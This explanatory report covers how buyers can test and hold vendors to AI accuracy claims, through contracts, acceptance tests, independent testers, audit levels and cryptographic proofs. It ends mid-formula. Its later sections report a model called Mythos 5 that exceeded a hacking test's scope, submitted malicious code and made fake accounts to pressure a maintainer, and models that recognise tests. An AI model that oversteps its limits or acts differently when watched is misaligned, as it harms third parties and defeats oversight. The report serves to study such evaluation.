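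The court accepted that a jury could blame the bug for the lost grant. It noted that most courts treat ordinary software as goods, but held that the UCC did not apply because Kuali gave its software away almost free and Marquette was really paying for hosting and maintenance. That left the university with the remedies in its contract, which were to terminate and get back any prepaid fees. Another clause, which excluded lost revenue and consequential damages, also defeated Marquette's negligence claim.

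Another court might decide differently about a vendor that charges for its software. In an earlier case that LexBlog describes, a court rejected the antivirus company AVG's argument that its PC-repair program was a service. Amendments to the UCC drafted in 2022 let some sales rules apply to the goods in a mixed deal even when services make up most of it. Law360's *Mass. Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services* gives the example of an air conditioner that costs less than its installation. The amendments may not help a hospital that uses an AI tool only through a web browser, because the deal may include no goods.

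Buyers are safest if they write the vendor's promise into the contract, where it is binding whether the product is a good or a service. The National Academies Press also advises public transport agencies to state which law governs a technology contract, so that a court doesn't have to decide later.

### Terms that make a claim testable

A promise of "98% accuracy" is hard to enforce if the contract doesn't define an error. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns that non-experts sometimes confuse accuracy with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For a detector, the contract should set separate limits on missed cases and false alarms. For hospital summaries, it should specify which mistakes count, who judges them and what happens when the judges disagree.

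The buyer then needs a trial on its own data, because the vendor's test may have used easier cases. The contract can make this trial an acceptance test, which the product must pass before the buyer has to accept or pay for it. The test needs a sample size and a pass mark.

Suppose a vendor promises material errors in at most 2% of summaries, and a hospital would find 5% intolerable.

| Agreed test | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 2% | If it is 3% | If it is 5% |
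|---|---|---|---|
| 100 summaries, at most 4 with errors | 95% | 82% | 44% |
| 400 summaries, at most 12 with errors | 94% | 58% | 4% |

The smaller test is fair to the vendor but would let through nearly half of the intolerable products. The larger one protects both sides reasonably well. Its pass mark is 3%, above the promised 2%, because otherwise a vendor that kept its promise exactly would fail about 40% of the time by bad luck. Two reviewers who spend five minutes on each summary would need about 67 hours, which most hospitals could spare for an important purchase.

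No acceptance test of this size could check a promise of one severe error in 100,000. The contract can instead specify what happens if errors turn up later. If the promise is true, a hospital that uses 10,000 summaries a year has less than a 0.5% chance of two or more such errors in one year. An honest vendor would therefore risk very little by giving the hospital a right to cancel after the second confirmed error in a year. This right protects the hospital only if somebody looks for errors, so the contract should also fund regular spot checks.

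A passed test is weak evidence about a product that has since changed. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* lists a new model version, revised instructions, an altered safety filter and a different source of documents among the changes that may invalidate earlier results. Zava (2026) argues in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that notice of a change should come with access to the new version and a chance to test it.

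The remedy should match what the buyer stands to lose. Credits are enough for a transcription tool that garbles names, but a hospital whose summaries omit allergies needs to be able to stop using the product immediately. The buyer also needs written permission to report test results, since some vendors forbid customers to publish them.

### A model clause

A hospital's lawyer would have to adapt this clause to local law and to the rest of the contract.

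> The Vendor promises that no more than 2% of summaries will contain a material error, meaning a false statement, or a missing allergy, current medicine or diagnosis, that could change a patient's care. Two clinicians chosen by the Hospital will judge whether a summary contains a material error, and a third, chosen by both sides, will settle any disagreement. Before the Hospital pays, the clinicians will check 400 summaries drawn at random from its own patients. The Hospital will accept the product if 12 or fewer contain a material error. If more do, the Vendor may correct the product and repeat the test once, on new summaries. After a second failure, the Hospital may cancel and will owe nothing. The Vendor will give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources, with access to the new version. The Hospital may repeat the test before switching and once in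 any six months. If the product fails, the Vendor will either restore the last version that passed, or refund all fees paid since that version passed and let the Hospital cancel. The Hospital may publish the version tested, the number of summaries checked and the number with errors. This clause overrides any disclaimer in the Vendor's other terms. The Vendor's liability for breaking this promise is limited to one year's fees.

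The second attempt mainly helps vendors with decent products. It raises the chance of passing from 94% to over 99% if the error rate is 2%, but only from 4% to 7% if it is 5%. A product with a 3% error rate would pass 82% of the time with two attempts, so a hospital that can't tolerate that rate should remove the second attempt or ask for a larger sample.

### What federal agencies found when they bought AI

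Large public buyers have also signed contracts without such terms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Officials on Maven, a military system that analyses imagery, said they had begun without well-defined requirements to get the technology quickly. They found they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and later added performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

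The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract for software that helped write disaster plans, because awarding a new one would have taken too long. That limited the terms it could add, and it couldn't require the vendor to test the product after the award. On another FEMA project, staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for other staff who might use the same contract. None of the four agencies collected such lessons systematically.

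GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so we can't tell from them how common these problems are, but they do show that being large isn't enough to get a buyer good terms. Some officials did better by testing first. Maven officials awarded small contracts to several vendors before committing to larger ones.

Nari Johnson of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that the cities often acquired AI outside their usual purchasing process. For example, a department might accept a free trial, or an existing supplier might add an AI feature. The city may then have no chance to negotiate an acceptance test.

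### The federal rules now in force

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It tells agencies to test products before and after purchase. For independent evaluations, they should use data that resembles their own work and that the vendor can't see. According to TAIRC, results from vendor-run tests should be detailed enough for others to reproduce where practicable, and the memorandum encourages returning to the old version if a new one performs badly.

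OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, covers language models and requires much weaker evidence. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, user guidance, a way to report problems and documents such as a model card, which typically describes a model's training, risks and benchmark scores. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that this lets vendors evaluate themselves, and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". More than 20 procurement professionals she interviewed agreed that evaluations should be independent. Her organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but the objection is sound, since a high benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well a model performs an agency's own task.

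She slightly overstates the April memorandum when she says it *requires* independent evaluation, because GAO lists testing before an award among the steps that agencies are encouraged to take. M-26-04 also lets agencies ask for more than the minimum. An agency can therefore ask for proper tests, or rely on the vendor's scores if it is in a hurry.

Both memoranda still appear to be in force. The OECD lists M-25-22 as active, M-26-04 expires two years after it was issued, and the White House list of 2026 memoranda shows no replacement for either through late June.

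The newest rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. It took effect on 19 October 2026 for purchases in which a language model is a material feature. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may test the model for truthfulness and safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes the outputs less accurate or weakens the safeguards. The law firm alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't cancel these rights with its standard click-through agreement. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

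These rights are useful to a buyer, but the contractor owes only "reasonable efforts" on accuracy. An agency that wants a maximum error rate still has to write one into the order.

### Insurance for AI performance

A vendor's promise is worth little if the vendor can't afford to keep it, but insurance can help. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. Typically, a vendor guarantees its customer a stated level of performance, and Munich Re covers the vendor's cost if the product falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both companies examine the system before offering cover.

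The insurer's price can be informative because the insurer has its own money at risk. If it charges $8,000 to cover a fixed $100,000 payment, it presumably expects to pay less than 8% of the time. But the buyer has to know what triggers the payment. Armilla's policies can pay out when performance falls well below its starting level, for instance from 95% to 85%. This protects a customer if performance gets worse, but it wouldn't help one who was told 98% and got a steady 95%. The buyer should ask what the insured threshold is, which test it is based on and who receives the money.

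Other insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability cover. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' approval for exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. A certificate showing that a vendor has liability insurance is therefore not enough, because the policy may exclude the errors the buyer is worried about.

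### Small buyers and cautious vendors

Small buyers often can't change a vendor's contract. A clinic that pays $5,000 a year is unlikely to get its own warranty, and negotiating one could cost more than the subscription. It can still ask for things that cost the vendor little, such as a written definition of an error, a month's trial on its own records and the right to cancel after an update. If the vendor refuses these, the clinic can buy month by month or negotiate jointly with other clinics. It can also avoid depending on the software. Marquette submitted its application hours before the deadline, although its own guidelines called for submitting three days early, which might have left enough time to find and fix the error.

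Vendors have a good argument against unlimited liability. At the error rate Pieces advertised, its summaries could have contained 54 severe errors, and a few lawsuits worth millions could have bankrupted the company even if its claim was true. The federal government also accepts limits. After industry objected to GSA's first draft, the June version capped decommissioning costs and gave vendors a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause sets that cap at 25% of the affected order.

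This argument doesn't apply to a capped refund. Suppose the hospital's annual fee is $50,000 and the vendor loses all of it if the product fails the acceptance test twice. A vendor with a 2% error rate would lose about $190 on average, while one with a 5% rate would lose about $46,500. A buyer should therefore treat a refusal of unlimited liability as weak evidence that the vendor doubts its claim, and a refusal to refund the fee when the product misses the advertised figure as much stronger evidence.

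A refund deters a vendor only when the fee is large enough to matter. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in 2025 to supply its Grok model to federal agencies for $0.42 per agency. A full refund of that amount is no deterrent, so the agency relies instead on its right to test the model and stop using it.

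## Independent tests that keep the vendor's secrets

A federal agency can negotiate the right to test a model for itself, but a clinic that pays $5,000 a year usually can't, and a reporter has no contract with the vendor. An independent tester can test the product once for all of them. The vendor gives the tester confidential access to the product, and the tester publishes its method and results without revealing how the product works or what the test questions were. Readers then have to trust the tester instead of the vendor. That makes sense only if the vendor can't pick the questions, edit the findings or stop their publication, which rules out tests like the one Evolv paid NCS4 to run.

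### How NIST tests face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests companies' face recognition software in this way. According to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test*, NIST planned to start accepting software continuously in February 2017. *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (NIST, 2021) sets out the terms, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains the procedure.

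1. The vendor signs an agreement that NIST will publish its results under its own name. NIST doesn't accept anonymous entries.
2. The vendor adapts its software to a standard interface, so that NIST can run every company's product in the same way. It sends NIST encrypted, ready-to-run software, which NIST must protect as confidential and may not pass on without permission.
3. NIST runs the software on a few sample images to confirm that it gives the same outputs as on the vendor's computers.
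4. NIST then tests it on a much larger private collection. The software may not learn from these images or contact any server. If it tries to make a connection, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests.
5. NIST publishes error rates for whole collections, types of image and groups of people, along with measures such as speed.

NIST later renamed the programme but kept the procedures for taking part, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. It charged nothing to enter a recent video test (*FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*), so it had no fee to lose by reporting a bad result.

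These rules make hidden selection difficult. A vendor can't withdraw after NIST receives its software, and it can normally submit only one version every four months. Submitting 27 versions, the number Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena, would take nearly nine years, and NIST would keep a public report on each. A small gap remains because NIST doesn't post results for software that runs too slowly, and it lets vendors fix software that crashes.

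A larger gap is that vendors can submit software they don't sell. A vendor could submit a slow, accurate version and sell a faster one. A buyer should ask which submission matches the product on offer and have the answer written into the contract.

### Why chatbots are harder to test this way

NIST can score face recognition automatically because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Scoring an AI-written hospital summary requires expert reviewers, who may disagree. Face recognition software also runs offline on NIST's computers, while a chatbot usually runs on its developer's servers and may need to search the web.

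Grother and colleagues note that a face recognition model normally stays fixed until the vendor upgrades the software, but a chatbot's developer can change its set-up at any time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call such changes "configuration drift" and warn that they can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

NIST is trying to extend private testing to other kinds of AI. In July 2026 it launched a programme in which outside organisations can supply unpublished data and a task, and developers can submit models (NIST, 2026). The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and warn readers not to expect similar results on other tasks. A group of hospitals might eventually use the programme to compare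 summary tools on private records, but NIST is accepting very few new tests in the first phase.

### What outside testers of frontier models see

Developers let some outsiders test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) before release, mainly for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading systems before and after release and helps developers strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI can get access that customers can't. For example, it tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the model's usual cyber safeguards.

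Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant this access through individual contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can strongly influence what testers examine and publish. A report on Mythos 5.2 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, appeared as a section of Anthropic's own system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Readers would have stronger assurance if METR could publish whatever it found, though this arrangement doesn't mean Anthropic changed METR's findings. AISI publishes reports on its own website. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, but readers can't get one product's score from a general trend.

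Developers can also decline a test. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. American testers did see it. Anthropic said that only US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The government had imposed an export ban on the previous generation that summer and then restored access, so Anthropic could plausibly have had a reason other than fear of a bad result. But because testing is voluntary, a developer with something to hide could make the same choice.

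The American government's arrangements are more secretive. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but buyers can't learn much from hearing that a model has been through the government's tests unless they know what those tests measure.

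### What testers found in 2026

On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a hacking test the previous month. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the incident caused no real-world harm.

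Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate in that test could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. Those figures don't estimate the rate in ordinary use, where customers have different tasks and the safeguards are on. The incident is still important evidence, because a company relying on the model to respect limits would want to know that it had ignored them.

The public got an unusually full account because AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings on the same day in October, so readers could compare the two. AISI also had to correct its own methods. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

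Preparing for outside review can also expose what a company's own search missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a group of transcripts its search had missed (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, an outside tester had built the tests and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so testers can make serious errors too.

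These findings have little bearing on whether a model leaves an allergy out of a hospital summary. If a buyer asks about accuracy and the vendor replies that a government institute tested the underlying model, the vendor is answering a different question.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can describe anything from a few weeks of querying a model to years of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

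| Level | What auditors get | What they can reasonably conclude | When the paper expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | They found no glaring problem, provided that what the company told them is true | January 2026, when the paper came out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper access, with internal test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | The company ran a sample of its tests as described, and the audited model appears to match the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
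| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to models, relevant messages and decisions | They can assess risks across the company and look for deliberate deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous monitoring, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | They can rule out serious deception by the company | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares the first level, AAL-1, to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. The date for AAL-2 has passed, but most of the testing described above still looks closer to AAL-1. Sharing internal transcripts with METR goes further.

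Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, which would get more business if companies adopted the proposal. The paper's distinction between audit levels is still useful. An audit at either of the first two levels may catch an honest mistake but is much less likely to catch fraud, because the auditors still depend on what the company shows them. A buyer should ask a vendor what level an audit was, or ask for the facts in the table's second column if nobody has assigned a level.

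### When testers don't know which model answered

Testers can follow a sound method and still measure the wrong model. Anthropic screened requests to Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Testers who used the API got a refusal unless they turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

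The testing company Vals AI published scores for both possibilities.

| How Vals AI treated refused questions | Overall index | GPQA Diamond, a science test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answered them | 75.14% | 93.18% |
| Counted as failures | 74.92% | 55.56% |

The rerouting barely changed the overall index, but on the science test, about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score must have come from Opus 4.8. Both scores accurately describe something a customer could buy, but neither measures Fable 5's own ability in science. A biology company would need to know whether its software had the fallback turned on. Vals AI published both scores, which was much more helpful than the single blended figure that another tester, Artificial Analysis, gave.

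An AAL-2 audit would partly deal with this problem by comparing statistical patterns in the audited model's output with those of the model customers use. Ordinary testers can at least search the logs and report how many answers came from each model.

Testers also have secrets, and the need to protect them can prevent a test. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. ARC Prize therefore declined to test the model on its private questions, because a developer that has the questions could train on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt to protect both sides' secrets with sealed hardware.

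### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports on tests of whether a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 would behave as intended. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test.

Suppose a model never misbehaves on inputs it classifies as likely tests but misbehaves on 5% of all others. If it classifies 96% of test runs as likely tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of runs. Customers whose requests are never classified that way would see it in 5%, which is 25 times as often. More test runs wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias.

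That example is deliberately extreme, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure whether suspecting a test affected Mythos 5.2's choices. Its reviewers used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and an AI judge scored what they found. The judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much, so readers don't know how far to adjust the safety results, or in which direction.

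AISI's investigation of the July incident is a good reason to consider that a model may behave either better or worse in a test than in ordinary use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A model that thinks nobody real will suffer may behave worse. This doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5, which frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

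XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. Test scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Testers can often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

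Buyers should apply this doubt mainly to claims about safety and obedience. A model is much less likely to transcribe a consultation differently when the situation looks like a test. For a claim that an agent won't exceed its permissions, buyers should give more weight to records from ordinary use, if someone has checked them for violations.

### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

Testers can also report a wrong result because the correct one would lose them money. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

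The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half under the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

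The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the overall results don't show how much each one contributed. For example, a central pool might achieve little without the repeat measurements. Repeat checks are harder to interpret for hospital summaries than for smoke, because a second reviewer may honestly disagree with the first. The experiment is still strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, and that the distortion can be large even where the law requires an audit.

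### Should the buyer or the vendor pay?

Economic theory gives a reason to let the vendor pay for testing. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares a market in which sellers buy certificates with one in which buyers pay for checks. If certifiers are honest, buyers learn more when sellers pay, because they can also learn from a missing certificate.

Suppose a good product is worth $50,000 to a hospital and a bad one $10,000. A good vendor will pay $5,000 for a certificate that lets it charge more, but a bad vendor won't, because the test would expose it. Hospitals can therefore tell good vendors from bad ones, much as they could when vendors disclosed their own quality for free.

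Now suppose that hospitals pay the $5,000 for the check and good vendors charge $40,000. A bad vendor can charge $40,000 too and hope nobody checks. If hospitals always checked, bad vendors would stop doing this, and checking would become a waste of money. The market settles where one in six of the vendors charging $40,000 is bad and hospitals check 75% of the time, so some hospitals still buy bad products. Buying without a check risks a $30,000 loss one time in six, which costs $5,000 on average, the same as the check. A bad vendor charging $40,000 makes the sale a quarter of the time, so it averages $10,000, the same as if it had honestly charged $10,000.

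The certifier may profit from the confusion. If it raises its fee to $7,500, the share of bad vendors among those charging $40,000 can rise to one in four, and hospitals will still check just as often. Stahl and Strausz find the same perverse incentive in their model, and add that checks paid for by buyers can work better if a subsidy brings their price below cost.

Their conclusion depends on the certifier telling the truth. They call manipulation a primary concern but leave it out of the model, and in Gujarat it was the main problem. The two studies are compatible if a vendor can pay for a test without controlling who runs it. A trade body could collect a fee from every vendor that wants a test, assign testers at random and pay them regardless of what they find.

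### Making a vendor-paid test informative

Few AI products have a public body to test them or a central pool to pay for testing. Suppose a good test costs $60,000 and would save each of 40 hospitals $5,000. Together they would save $200,000, but no single hospital would spend $60,000 to save $5,000. The vendor might pay for the test, because it can show the result to all 40. Buyers who rejected all vendor-paid tests would often have only the vendor's own figures left.

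A paid test is much less informative if the vendor can hide a failure and try again. Suppose 90% of good products and 30% of bad ones would pass a test, and a buyer starts with a 30% chance that the product is good. A pass raises that chance to 56% if the vendor had one attempt and had to publish the result. If the vendor could quietly try three testers and publish only a pass, 66% of bad products would get one, and a pass would raise the chance to only 39%.

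The main terms for a closed demonstration apply here too, except that the tester, not the buyer, should choose the cases. Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosing financial ties, preventing companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and making people wait before they move between an auditor and the companies it audits. Together with the practices of NIST and the Gujarat experiment, their advice suggests some further terms that a buyer can look for in a vendor-paid test:

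- The tester's fee doesn't depend on the result.
- The vendor can't withdraw once the test has started.
- The vendor may correct factual mistakes in a draft, but the tester decides what to change and discloses the vendor's requests.
- A second tester repeats a random sample of the scoring.
- The report says which changes to the product would make the results out of date.

The tester should also get the product the way customers do, where possible. Stahl and Strausz mention Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer testing organisation that used to order products directly from manufacturers. It started buying them in shops after finding that manufacturers had manipulated the samples. An AI tester can similarly open an ordinary customer account without telling the vendor, and compare a few hundred answers from it with those from the account the vendor supplied.

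## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of a test result

Readers of an independent test have to trust the tester, and the tester often has to trust the vendor not to keep the questions or switch the model. Cryptography and specialised chips can replace some of this trust with evidence that anyone can check by computer. They work best for the narrow purpose of confirming that a particular model got a particular score.

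### Fixing the model and the questions in advance

A commitment fixes the contents of a file without showing them to anyone. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

Before a test, the vendor can publish a hash of its model and the tester can publish a hash of the questions and answers. If either of them later swaps a file, the new file's hash will not match the published one. In a closed demonstration, the hashes can replace the trusted person who holds the sealed inputs.

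A hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, commits the vendor only to those weights. The vendor should also commit to the harness, instructions and settings, since these can change a score a great deal, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. If a file is short, its hash can reveal its contents. For an answer key of 20 yes-or-no answers, an outsider can hash all 1,048,576 possible keys and see which matches. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing.

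A commitment doesn't show that anyone ran the test. A vendor could publish a genuine hash of its model and then invent the score, so it also needs a way to prove that the score came from that model.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a vendor could use one to prove that the model whose hash it published answered at least 450 of 500 questions correctly.

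1. The vendor converts the model into a circuit, which is a fixed list of simple arithmetic operations. This produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. It runs the model on every question in the ordinary way and records the answers.
3. For each question, it makes a proof that the committed weights produce the recorded answer. The question is a public input to this proof, and the weights are a secret one.
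4. It combines the 500 proofs into one, which also compares the answers with the key and counts the correct ones.
5. Anyone with the small key can check the final proof without seeing the weights.

The check works because the vendor has to encode the whole computation in polynomials, such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. It commits to them and then gives their values at points it couldn't predict. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a billion and there are 10³⁷ possible points, a false computation has at most one chance in 10²⁸ of passing a check at a random point. The vendor also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

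The weights stay secret, but South and colleagues note that their method reveals the model's general design. The vendor can choose whether to publish the model's individual answers. Publishing them lets readers calculate, for example, whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with one group of people, but it also lets competitors train a copycat model on them. If the vendor hides them, readers learn only the overall result.

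This method can't keep the questions secret from the vendor, because the vendor has to run the model on them to make the proof. The vendor should therefore commit to its model before it sees the questions, and the tester will need new questions for the next test.

### How long a proof takes

South and colleagues measured how long it took to prove a single output from several small models.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
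|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, a set of decision trees | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| LSTM, an older kind of text model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

At these speeds, proving the small classifier's results on 10,000 images would take about nine hours. Proving one token (a word or part of a word) from the language model took 46 minutes. Even if each answer were a single token, a test of 500 multiple-choice questions would take 16 days, unless the vendor divided the work among several computers. The key for making the proofs took up 219 gigabytes.

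Researchers have since made these proofs much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Each proof leaks some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

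Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one high-end GPU, and that checking the proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds.

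At that speed, 500 multiple-choice questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take under 80 minutes for a model more than a million times larger than nanoGPT. Longer answers are harder. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally covers only the next token after the input text, but an optional mode covers a whole reply to a looser standard.

Computing costs are no longer a serious obstacle for a test that a vendor runs once. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which would be $32 for 500 questions. Computing costs are still an obstacle to proving every reply to every customer, because the proofs would take 41 to 50 times as much computing as the replies themselves with Sable, and 72 to 94 times as much with FlashProve.

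### Proofs of a slightly different model

A proof may describe a slightly different model from the one customers use, because of rounding in computer arithmetic. AI models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

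A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same question. Occasionally this changes a word, which then changes everything after it. Systems such as Sable and FlashProve need exact results, so they convert the model's numbers to whole numbers and prove what the converted version does.

The conversion changes some of the model's outputs. Given the same text from Wikipedia, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time. FlashProve's version of Maverick did so at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Many of these differences probably don't matter. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 points on a mathematics test. A buyer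 could reasonably ignore a gap that small, but it could create or remove a narrow lead over a competitor. The vendor could avoid this problem by selling the converted version, since the proven result would then apply to the model the buyer uses.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, takes another approach, which is to leave the model alone and allow for rounding. The vendor runs its normal floating-point model and commits to a record of the calculations. The proof then covers a random sample of them and shows that each result is within the error that rounding could cause. If a share *σ* of the calculations is wrong, the chance that *k* samples all miss the wrong ones is

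(1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*

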